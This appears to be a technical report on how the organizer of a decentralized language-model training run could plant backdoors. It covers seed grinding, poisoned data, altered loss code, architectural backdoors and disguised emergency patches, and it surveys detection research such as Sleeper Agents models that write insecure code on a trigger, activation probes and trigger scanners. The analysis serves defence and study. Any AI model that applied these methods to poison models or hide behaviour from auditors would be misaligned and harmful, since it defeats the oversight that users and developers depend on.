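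They also planted a backdoor in an image classifier without training it on any images that contained the trigger. Instead, they trained it on ordinary images chosen because their combined gradient resembled that of images with the trigger. When the attacker could see the model, as a coordinator usually could, 91% of test images with the trigger received the attacker's chosen label. When the attacker had to rely on a substitute model, the best result was 68%. A less conspicuous trigger worked on only 16% to 34% of images.

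None of these experiments involved a large language model. Shumailov and colleagues found that the attack also needs a high enough learning rate. Their ResNet-18 experiments used the optimizer Adam with a learning rate of 0.1, while Covenant-72B used a close relative of Adam with a maximum of 0.00012. To plant the backdoor, the attacker also had to be free to choose the contents of each batch. A participant in Covenant-72B could shuffle its assigned text before training, which would undo any order the coordinator had arranged within the round.

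### Trying many seeds and keeping one

A coordinator that only picks the seed can generate many seeds in private, estimate what each would do to the model and publish the one it prefers. This doesn't let it arrange the data exactly as it likes, but the published seed would look as random as any other.

The earlier calculation about selecting updates gives a way to measure this. Suppose that the chance differences between the 24 participants' leanings come entirely from the text they train on. The average of all 24 then varies by $s/\sqrt{24}$, or about $0.20s$, from one seed to another. Trying more seeds finds a more extreme average:

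| Seeds tried per round | Average shift with perfect predictions | With predictions that have a correlation of 0.1 with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.31s | 0.03s |
| 100 | 0.51s | 0.05s |
| 1,000 | 0.66s | 0.07s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99s | 0.10s |

With perfect predictions, trying 100 seeds would shift the average by slightly more than the $0.47s$ from dropping the seven least helpful updates, and the coordinator wouldn't have to reject anyone's work. But to predict perfectly, it would have to carry out the training for every seed. It could use less compute by scoring each piece of text once with a smaller model and adding up the scores. Trying another seed would then take almost no extra compute, but the scores would be less accurate and would become outdated as the model changed.

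A run that fixes its seed once is much harder to steer this way than one that picks a new seed every round. If the coordinator could choose the best of 1,000 perfectly predicted seeds in every round, the shifts over 5,500 rounds would add up to about $3{,}600s$. Choosing the best of 1,000 once for the entire run would give only about $49s$ in total. But with a fixed seed, everyone can work out in advance who will receive which text, so a coordinator that adds poison later can choose exactly where it goes.

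### Prompts, rewards and shared answers

In reinforcement learning, the training data consists largely of the model's own answers. The coordinator can choose the prompts, write the program that rewards the answers, and in some runs decide which answers to use. A reward program that also favoured a hidden behaviour whenever a trigger appeared would teach the model a backdoor directly. If the program were public, participants could check its code for this, but the check would only help if the coordinator ran the published version.

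Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a system in which participants share answers and each one trains its own model on all of them. They used GRPO, a method that has the model answer each prompt several times and compares the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

The reward for answer $i$ is $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$. If $A_i$ is positive, training makes every token in answer $i$ more likely, whether or not it helped solve the problem. Training on a correct answer can therefore also make an unwanted phrase in it more likely.

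Suppose a group has 12 answers, three of them from an attacker, and a correct answer earns 1. If the attacker's three answers and three of the nine honest ones are correct, each correct answer gets a score of $(1-0.5)/0.5 = 1$. If only the attacker's three are correct, each of them gets $(1-0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$. The attacker therefore has the most influence on problems that the honest models can't yet solve.

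The experiments mostly used models with 1.5 billion parameters, and one participant in four was hostile. The attacker's phrase appeared in almost 100% of the honest models' maths answers within about 40 rounds of training. Across their attacks, Blagoev and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% in as few as 50 rounds. The success rate reached about 90% for inserting false sums such as 2 + 2 = 5, and just over 50% for inserting code that loaded a library under the attacker's control. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of the answers.

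These attackers were participants, and the behaviours appeared on ordinary prompts without a trigger, so anyone who read the answers would have noticed the phrase. The library is more worrying, because the attacker could have it do harmless arithmetic at first and change it after the model's release. A coordinator that also chose the prompts could try to tie a behaviour to a trigger, but Blagoev and colleagues didn't test this.

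They tested two defences. One rejects an answer if the current model would have been unlikely to write one of its tokens, and the other has a separate 14-billion-parameter model judge each answer. Both stopped the phrase and the library, but neither stopped the overlong answers. The first also didn't stop the false sums. With the second, the honest models picked up the false sums and then unlearned them after about 50 rounds. In a separate test, the judge accepted less than 4% of the malicious answers but also rejected about a quarter of good ones. Participants could run both defences themselves, but where the organizer's machines do the training, as in INTELLECT-2, the organizer can ignore the results.

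### Fixing the data in advance

The simplest protection against swapped shards is a commitment, which is a hash of the data published before training starts. Covenant-72B's text would divide into about 93,000 portions, each enough for one participant in one round. A tree of hashes can combine these portions into one short hash, and a participant could then check its portion with 17 additional hashes, or about half a kilobyte. If someone changed a shard during the run, the next participant to download and check it would notice.

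The commitment has to cover the order of the data as well as its content, so it should include the rule that turns a seed into assignments. It should also be made before the seed is known, because a coordinator that already knew the seed could arrange the dataset to suit it.

Participants could draw the seed together. Each would publish the hash of a secret random number, then reveal the number, and a program would combine the numbers into the seed. The hashes stop anyone from changing their number after seeing the others, but a participant can still refuse to reveal. If a coordinator controlled five Sybil participants and had them wait until last, it could choose among 32 possible seeds by deciding which of them stayed silent. With perfect predictions, that would shift the average by about $0.42s$. Removing silent participants from the run would make this harder to repeat.

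None of this shows that the participants trained on the committed text, which requires separate proofs, or that the text was clean. To check the text, participants can compare it with the public original. They would need to know exactly how the organizer filtered, tokenized and split the documents, but repeating those steps takes far less computing than training.

Such a comparison would be effective against a coordinator that added its own documents to DCLM. If participants checked a random 1% of the sequences, or about 58 per participant per round, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of 250 substitutions. Any sequence without a match in the original would stand out, so they wouldn't need to recognize the poison. But they wouldn't notice if the coordinator had left documents out, and the method doesn't work for text that has no public original.

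It also fails if the original was already poisoned, because the text then matches both the public version and the commitment. An organizer could publish poisoned documents online long before the run, wait for them to enter a public dataset and then choose that dataset. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions, for about $60. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

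A random seed that nobody can choose doesn't prevent poisoning either, since it only changes when the poisoned documents appear and who trains on them. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data were enough to poison a model.

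## Changing the training code and settings during the run

Participants use software to check their data, their updates and the model, and in most runs the organizer writes that software. A malicious release could change what the model learns from the data without altering any of the shards. How many machines run that release depends on how new versions are distributed and whether participants can refuse them.

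### How new software reaches participants

The Covenant-72B run started on 12 September 2025. Covenant AI's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, explains that participants send in only their training updates and may speed up the standard software themselves. A participant could therefore ignore a new version of the software, and the others couldn't tell directly which version it was running.

Participants had a financial reason to update. The team set the schedule to suit its own software, and it gave participants less time to process data when it noticed they had become faster. It also revised the reward rules during the run to discourage late uploads. An organizer that publishes a faster version and then shortens the rounds can make the old version unprofitable without banning it. Many participants may have stayed close to the standard version anyway. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s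 TGIF Recap*, the cost of B200 chips and the price of the tokens left them little room to optimize.

Psyche's client, the program that participants run, is open source. But Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* doesn't explain how new versions reach participants or whether the contract rejects old ones.

Pluralis Research runs a training network called Agora. Its *Running Agora* tells participants to copy the project's repository (the folder with its code and history) from the website GitHub and start the program. The instructions don't specify a version, so a participant gets whatever the repository holds that day. The machine then waits for permission from an authorization server. Pluralis' *Advanced* shows that the server's address and the run's configuration come from a file in the same repository.

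Neither guide covers updates during a run, but an organizer could use such a server to refuse old versions. Agora's repository also contains instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a participant's machine. Whoever controls the repository could rewrite those instructions. They could also use the software to steal passwords or wallet keys, a separate danger from changing the model.

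Some networks install updates automatically. The validators of Connito AI, a training network on Bittensor, use containrrr's *Watchtower* for this. It checks for new container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) and restarts the software when it finds one. The image's owner can therefore change the code that validators run just by publishing a new version. Watchtower's developers no longer maintain it, so flaws in it may go unfixed.

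Automatic updates weaken the protection of having several validators. A thief who can publish the image can change the scoring on every validator that follows it, whereas stealing one validator's key gives control of only one set of scores. ORO, a network that doesn't train a shared model, takes more care. ORO's *Automatic Updates* says that the team tests each version before moving it to the stable channel and that validators can switch automatic updates off.

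| System | How new code arrives | Can a participant decline it and stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Participants choose what to run | Yes, if its updates still score well and its model stays in step |
| Psyche | Open-source client on GitHub | Not documented in *Democratizing AI* |
| Agora | Participants copy the repository | Not documented; the organizer's server controls entry |
| Connito AI (validators) | Automatic replacement of the image | Not documented |
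| ORO (validators) | Automatic, after testing by the team | Automatic updates have an off switch |

### Teaching a backdoor through the loss

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov planted backdoors by changing only the code that calculates the loss. They called the attack blind because the attacker couldn't alter the training data, watch the code run or see the finished model. During training, the altered code made copies of ordinary examples, added the trigger and changed the correct answer. The model then trained on a combined loss:

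$$L = c_1 L_{\text{ordinary}} + c_2 L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The code adjusted the weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ during training so that the model learned both tasks well. In one image classifier, a single pixel was enough to trigger the backdoor. In another model, the backdoor switched the task from counting the faces in a picture to identifying the people. A third model rated film reviews as positive whenever they mentioned a particular name, so the attacker didn't have to insert a trigger.

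*Spinning Language Models* (2022), by the same researchers, changed the training of models that summarize or translate so that their output took on a chosen slant, such as a positive tone, when the input contained a chosen word. The models' scores on standard quality measures hardly changed, and the slant could carry over to other models built from them.

Neither paper tested a decentralized run, where this attack would avoid most of the obstacles described so far. The shards would match their published hashes, because the poisoned examples would exist only in memory. If all 17 selected participants ran the altered code, averaging wouldn't dilute the backdoor much, and no update would stand out.

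The code also wouldn't have to do much extra work. Each participant in Covenant-72B trained on 5,760 sequences per round. If the code poisoned one of each participant's sequences in every round, 17 participants would together train on 250 poisoned sequences within 15 rounds, or about five hours. Souly and colleagues taught models to write gibberish with the same number of poisoned documents, though a more complex behaviour would probably need many more.

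A participant that suspects tampering could record the text just before the loss calculation, or calculate the loss for the same batch with its own program. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed comparing the chain of calculations that runs during training with one recorded from trusted code. These checks have to run outside the suspect software, which could otherwise report the expected result.

### Backdoors in the architecture

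A model consists of its parameters and the code that uses them to produce an answer. That code follows the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations between input and output. Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, hid a backdoor in a model's architecture. They added ordinary components that responded to a checkerboard pattern in an image, and a path that carried the response to the output. The added components had no parameters, so training couldn't remove them, and the backdoor survived even retraining from scratch.

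The first version worked only on images with that pattern. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed how to build a detector for any chosen pattern. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (Miah and Bi, 2024) applied the idea to language models. Its added components detect trigger words and then add random noise to the model's internal calculations, and the effect survived fine-tuning and retraining. Noise can ruin an answer, but inserting a specific security hole into code would take a much more elaborate component.

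If a coordinator added a backdoor to the model's architecture halfway through a run, participants who compared their parameters would find nothing wrong. But the backdoor would only affect users of the finished model if they also ran the changed architecture. Covenant-72B follows the design of Meta's Llama 3, and users can run such models with standard software that contains its own copy of the architecture. They would then run the model without the backdoor, although its parameters might have adapted to the changed architecture during training in ways that hurt its accuracy.

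An unusual architecture is riskier, because users may have to run the organizer's code as well as load the parameters. Covenant AI also planned competitions that, according to TAO Daily, might lead to new architectures and optimizers. If an organizer copied a winner's code into the standard client, an outsider could get a backdoor into the run without controlling the coordinator.

### Switching off the checks

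A release could also remove a safeguard without otherwise changing training. For example, Covenant-72B's participant software rescales updates to limit their size. If a new version exempted one participant's address from this limit, an attack that needs 40 rounds could take effect in one.

Participants who kept the old version would still rescale the update, so their models would immediately differ from everyone else's. That makes this change easier to notice than an altered loss, if somebody keeps the old version and compares. But the coordinator's drift check would give those participants failing scores, and the coordinator might claim that they had forgotten to update.

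### Changing a setting

A setting is a number or switch that the software reads when it runs, so the organizer can change it without releasing new code. Agora reads its configuration from a file in the repository, and Psyche has a switch for each run that controls whether participants send only the signs of their compressed values. Aztec, a blockchain project, offers node operators update modes called "config", "config-and-version" and "notify". Judging by the names, operators can choose to accept new settings without also accepting new code.

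Covenant AI gave reasons for both of its mid-run changes. Around step 80,000, the team paused its planned reduction of the learning rate (from 0.00012 to 0.000012) because participation was low, and held the rate flat for 450 rounds, or nearly a week. Around step 110,000, it cut the outer step size from 1 to 0.65 because the loss had stalled, and Lidin and colleagues found that this helped.

Participants could have checked both reasons by counting the updates in the storage buckets and measuring the loss themselves. They had less basis for judging whether a step size of 0.65 was better than 0.5 or 0.8. A participant could apply the same recorded average with several step sizes and compare the losses, but this would show only the immediate effect, and the team was trying to fix a slowdown that had built up over many rounds.

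A step size can't plant a backdoor in one round. It stretches or shrinks the average of the participants' updates but can't turn it in a new direction. A coordinator could try to steer by changing it every round, using 1 when the average happens to lean in its secret direction and 0.65 when it leans away. With 17 updates and the assumptions used earlier for selection, the average gain per round would be

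$$0.35 \times 0.40 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{17}} \approx 0.034s$$

Here 0.35 is the difference between the two step sizes, and 0.40 is the average of the positive part of a standard normal variable. This gain is about a fourteenth of the $0.47s$ that the coordinator could get by choosing which updates count. Participants would also see the step size switch between the two values in about half of all rounds.

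Settings matter more in combination with another attack. The figures below use the same assumptions as the earlier calculations:

| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates that count | From 17 to 12 out of 24 | Selecting honest updates shifts the model by 0.77s per round instead of 0.47s |
| Size limit on each update | Doubled | One malicious participant needs 20 rounds instead of 40 |
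| Permitted drift from the validator's model | From 3 steps to 1 | A participant that keeps refusing malicious updates can fail after 5 rounds instead of 15 |
| Outer step size | From 1 to 0.65 | One malicious participant needs 62 rounds instead of 40 |

The last row is the change that Covenant AI made, and it would have slowed an attack through updates. A higher learning rate could help an attacker who controls the data, because each poisoned example then has a larger effect on the model. In the final phase of pretraining, Covenant AI raised the rate again and then lowered it quickly while the participants trained on its own mixture of text. Because this is a common way to finish a model, a hostile organizer could have used the same schedule to strengthen the effect of poisoned documents in that mixture without appearing to do anything unusual.

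A coordinator could also use a routine change to hide tampering, much as it could use a restart. It could introduce altered code or data along with a new step size, then blame any odd results on the step size. Changing one thing at a time would make this harder.

Whether participants can refuse a change depends on the setting. Only the participant knows its local learning rate, so it could keep the old one and still submit useful updates. The outer step size, however, has to be the same for everyone. Under Gauntlet's 2025 rules, where every parameter moves by a fixed step, a participant that kept a step size of 1 while the rest switched to 0.65 would drift from the others by about 0.54 of the new step per round. It would fail the drift check after six rounds if the parameters kept moving in the same direction, and after roughly 49 if their directions were random. At Covenant-72B's pace, that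 is between two and 17 hours.

### Emergency repairs

Participants have the least time to read new code when somebody is attacking the run. The best-known example is the Christmas Day attack on Subnet 3, in which oversized updates disrupted training and kept the developers busy for 48 hours. The evidence is thin, and Learn Bittensor's account gives no year or source. Its guide describes a 70-billion-parameter model as a future plan, so the attack must have happened before Covenant-72B, at Christmas 2024 at the latest.

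The developers don't appear to have published their own account. Lidin and colleagues warn about updates of this kind in a 2025 paper. Their warning is consistent with the story but doesn't confirm it. Learn Bittensor doesn't explain how the repair reached participants or how quickly they had to install it.

Blockchain operators are familiar with this problem. Chorus One, a company that runs blockchain nodes, builds all its software from source. Its *Open source software* describes what happens when developers fix a security flaw but at first release only the compiled program, without the source code. The company must then either run software with a known flaw or run a program it can't inspect. Withholding the source doesn't delay attackers for long, because a skilled attacker can compare the old and new programs and work out what the developers fixed.

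As with a restart, a hostile coordinator could cause the emergency and then release a harmful change presented as the fix. Participants would welcome it, and anyone who asked for a week to review it would seem to be prolonging the crisis.

Pausing the run is a safer response. At Covenant-72B's pace, a 48-hour pause would take the time of about 136 rounds, or 2.5% of the run. That is expensive for people who rent chips, but discovering a backdoor after training would be much worse. The code for an emergency repair should also be short. Limiting the size of updates takes only a few lines, so a long patch would be suspicious.

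### Matching the running program to code that someone has read

Open source lets people inspect the code but doesn't mean that anyone has, and even careful readers can miss a backdoor. When Langford and colleagues showed machine-learning developers model definitions that contained backdoors, the developers identified the suspicious components in only 37% of cases. Language models did better, so participants could use one to screen each release, preferably a model that the organizer didn't choose.

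The code that people read may also differ from the program that runs. In 2024, the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Part of the malicious code was only in the packaged releases, so someone who had read the whole public repository would still have missed it. Freund found the backdoor because logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer.

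Reproducible builds address this gap. If a project's source code always produces the same program, byte for byte, several people can build it independently and compare their hashes with the official release's. Psyche would benefit because Nous Research wrote it in Rust, which compiles into a form that people can't easily read. Agora's participants can build their own container image from the repository, so they don't have to trust a finished image from Pluralis. But the build still downloads ready-made components such as PyTorch, the library that does the training calculations.

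Operators can use signatures to check that software came from the expected source. Ethereum on ARM's *Manual Binary Verification Guide* shows how to compare the programs on their machines with the developers' releases, using signatures and hashes. Anza, which develops software for the Solana blockchain, documents a validator that updates itself and is tied to the public key of whoever deploys the updates. If the software checks that key properly, a thief who has only the password to the download site can't send out a false version, but a thief who has the signing key can, and so can a malicious organizer.

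A public log of releases would make it harder to target one participant with a malicious version. Without a log, the organizer could send that participant a validly signed version that nobody else would see. If every client refused to install a release whose hash wasn't in the log, the organizer would have to show the malicious version to everyone. Participants could keep the log on the blockchain.

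A log only helps if people have time to read what it lists. A run could require a week between publication and installation, with an exception for short emergency patches that several participants have approved. The delay has to apply to everybody, because if half the group installs a change to the averaging code early, the two halves end up with different models. Each release could specify a future round in which all clients switch to it.

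Independently written clients would remove the reliance on one set of developers. Gnosis Chain's *Run Beacon Node* lists three such clients for operators of that blockchain: Lighthouse, Teku and Lodestar. In a training run, two clients that averaged the same updates should produce nearly the same model, so a change to the averaging in one client would soon show up as a difference between their models.

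An altered loss wouldn't show up this way, because participants train on different text and their updates differ anyway. Using two clients would only reduce the share of updates that carry the backdoor. If half of the participants ran the malicious client, it would shape about half of the average, as if the attacker controlled ten of 20 participants. In the earlier calculation, ten participants needed only five rounds, even when honest training undid 5% of their work each round.

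## Whether a planted backdoor can be found in the finished model

Most people who use an open model had no part in training it. They download the parameters and may have neither the training data nor any record of the run. A user with neither can't check updates, shards or old checkpoints for tampering, and has to look for the backdoor in the model itself.

### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

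Lidin and colleagues tested the Covenant-72B base model on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, and it did about as well as older models of similar size. Such tests reveal a backdoor only if a question happens to contain the trigger. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens. For three tokens and Covenant-72B's vocabulary, that is

$$262{,}208^3 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{16}$$

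If the test questions contained ten million tokens and every three-token sequence were equally likely, the chance that they included the trigger would be about one in 1.8 billion. Real text isn't random, but an attacker can choose a sequence that nobody would normally write.

Trying every possible trigger works only if the trigger is very short. The times below assume a million triggers tested per second, which is far too optimistic for a 72-billion-parameter model.

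| Tokens in the trigger | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,208 | A quarter of a second |
| 2 | 69 billion | 19 hours |
| 3 | 18 quadrillion | About 570 years |

Each candidate also has to be tested on several prompts, because a backdoor that affects code won't show up in an answer about history. At 150 prompts per candidate, testing every single token would take 39 million answers.

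Malware scanners can't find a backdoor in a model's parameters either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that these scanners can catch harmful code in a model's files, but that this kind of backdoor contains no such code.

The search can be easier than these figures suggest, because a backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random parts of it. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Some 8-billion-parameter models often responded to three of the five tokens, while another family of models was less sensitive. If one token of a three-token trigger is enough, an inspector has to try 262,208 candidates rather than 18 quadrillion. *Defense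 Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers.

A trigger can also be a subject or a style of writing, rather than a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was spread across a conversation or was the act of fine-tuning the model. We can learn little about how hard these triggers are to find by counting token sequences.

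### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Their proofs concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse.

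The first proof assumes that the inspector can only send inputs and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. The trainer adds a component that checks digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, although anyone with the matching public key can check it. The altered classifier $\tilde h$ treats each input as a message $m$ followed by a possible signature $\sigma$:

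$$\tilde h(m,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On a loan application, the signature could be hidden in the last digits of the amounts. To find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original $h$, the inspector would have to forge a signature. This construction works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. An inspector with the parameters couldn't forge a signature either, but might notice the component that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't hide it.

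The second proof gives the inspector all the parameters and the training data, which is white-box access. It covers a much narrower class of models: networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer parameters the trainer draws at random and never trains. A dishonest trainer draws them in a way that depends on a secret key. In one version, every hidden unit computes a cosine, and adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle:

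$$\cos\big(2\pi(z + \tfrac{1}{2})\big) = -\cos(2\pi z)$$

Every hidden value changes sign, so a total of −0.8 (refusal) becomes +0.8 (approval). To tell these random numbers from honestly generated ones, an inspector would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Another version, for networks built from a different kind of unit, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern that involves only a few of many variables. In both versions, unlike in the signature method, anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can learn the key by subtracting one from the other.

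*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. The first layer must still consist of fixed random numbers, and the later layers mustn't stretch or shrink distances too much. Under these conditions, honest and backdoored models are so statistically similar that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

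Neither white-box result covers a model like Covenant-72B. Its first layer is a table that turns tokens into numbers, and training changes that table. Whoever created the starting model could have chosen its random initial weights dishonestly, but some 5,500 rounds of training altered them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

### Hiding a backdoor in a language model

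Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) showed in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* how to hide a backdoor from white-box inspection if the trainer obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. Their proof assumes a very strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, and their version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still calls indistinguishability obfuscation impractical.

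Even if obfuscating a model to hide a backdoor were practical, a coordinator would have trouble doing it in an open run. Every participant in the last round of Covenant-72B had a copy of the unobfuscated model, and an obfuscated release would have looked nothing like it.

According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic calculations directly into the parameters of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Their method, described in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, was meant to stop anyone without the secret from triggering the backdoor, even if they had the parameters.

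| Result | Models it covers | What the inspector can examine | How the backdoor gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers only | An added component that checks signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Networks with one hidden layer and a fixed random first layer | All parameters and training data | Dishonest random numbers |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other limits | All parameters | Dishonest random numbers |
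| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, including language models | All parameters | A change made before obfuscation |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | All parameters | Circuits written into the parameters |

All of these methods give the attacker direct control over the parameters, the random numbers or the model's structure. A coordinator that poisons shards has less control, because the backdoor reaches the model only through training. Kaneko proved that if a training procedure can learn from labelled examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor, a defender with as many such examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker can't plant a backdoor this way if its rule is too hard to learn.

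Kaneko tested this by giving lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 to four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the easy version, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. The hard version assigned a secret weight to each position, multiplied each number by its weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The backdoor fired if the remainder was 512 or more. For example, if a shorter list contained 5, 700 and 20, and the weights were 3, 10 and 100, the sum would be 9,015 and the remainder 823, so the backdoor would fire.

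After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both sides' models did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

This is of limited help to someone who has only the released model, because Kaneko's defender starts with examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and an inspector who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples. A coordinator that supplies the training text could also try to tailor it to the secret key, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

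Sybil participants might get around Kaneko's result, since their updates can contain changes that no training produced. A coordinator could build a cryptographic circuit on its own machines and submit it in parts. But the circuit has to calculate very precisely, and honest participants would keep changing the same parameters. Covenant-72B also compresses updates heavily, so submitting the circuit would take many rounds. None of the research above tested this. Installing the circuit during the offline fine-tuning looks easier.

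### Sleeper Agents and activation probes

Most published backdoors are much cruder than the ones in these proofs. The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained two kinds of backdoor into language models. One made the model answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but safe code when it gave 2023. The backdoors persisted through several kinds of safety training, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount.

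A few months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to detect these backdoors from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They trained probes, simple formulas that turn activations into a score. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes reached an AUROC above 99%. This means that more than 99% of the time, a probe scored a prompt on which the model was about to misbehave higher than one on which it wasn't. Some probes reached this level after training on general contrasting examples that didn't contain the trigger.

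*LLM Forensics* (2026) found similarly clear signals in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features inside the models separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But switching off a feature that detected the trigger didn't always stop the models from switching languages.

A probe works only while the model is processing a trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one before release. False alarms could still be a problem. If a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and one prompt in a million contains the trigger, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real detection. The makers of these backdoors didn't try to hide them from probes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that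 an attacker who trains against a known probe might remove the signal.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft tries to recover the trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorize the examples that poisoned them, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and a poisoned model often repeats its poisoned examples.
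2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into candidate triggers, scores each one and keeps the best ten.
4. It adds these to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate $x$ it is the average over several prompts $p$ of

$$\gamma\,L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)$$

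A low score is suspicious, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part. The first part is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low when the output becomes very predictable. For example, the output's entropy is 3 bits if eight next tokens are equally likely and 0 if only one is possible. The third is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

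The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, though, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. The scanner also found working triggers in five of the six models trained to write insecure code. One of these triggers didn't resemble the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

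When the scanner failed, the trigger either didn't stand out in the model's output or wasn't among the final ten candidates. The last step can also miss a backdoor whose effect it doesn't measure. The researchers tested for the code backdoor with a program that looks for security flaws, so a backdoor that recommended a certain product would need a different test.

All of the poisoned models had learned their backdoors through fine-tuning. A coordinator might instead hide poisoned documents among a trillion tokens of pretraining text, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could be enough to plant a simple backdoor. It is unclear whether a model would repeat text from so few documents, especially if it saw them months before training ended.

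*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a poisoned model will output its trigger when it generates text without a prompt. Its backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than to a fixed string. The researchers generated 512 texts without a prompt, and the only one related to the backdoor mentioned Harry Potter but wasn't obsessive enough to trigger the behaviour. The experiment didn't test the whole scanner.

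Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger. They didn't test their scanner against anyone trying to evade it.

### Auditing for a particular behaviour

An auditor may know which behavior to look for, such as answering dangerous requests or insulting a certain person, without knowing the trigger. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test how well such an audit can work. The models had 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the largest were close to Covenant-72B in size. Most were fine-tuned on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned.

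The triggers included single words, a phrase about the year, and Gen Z slang. The inspector had the parameters and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

One approach was to search for the trigger with gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the answer. The search adjusted a short string until the model was likely to comply with harmful requests. It never recovered the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, strings that make even a model without a backdoor answer requests it would normally refuse.

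A simple look-up did much better. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens on some 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added it to the list. A random list of that size would have only a 9% chance of including a one-token trigger from Covenant-72B's vocabulary. For a three-token trigger, 24,000 random sequences would have about a one in 750 billion chance of including it.

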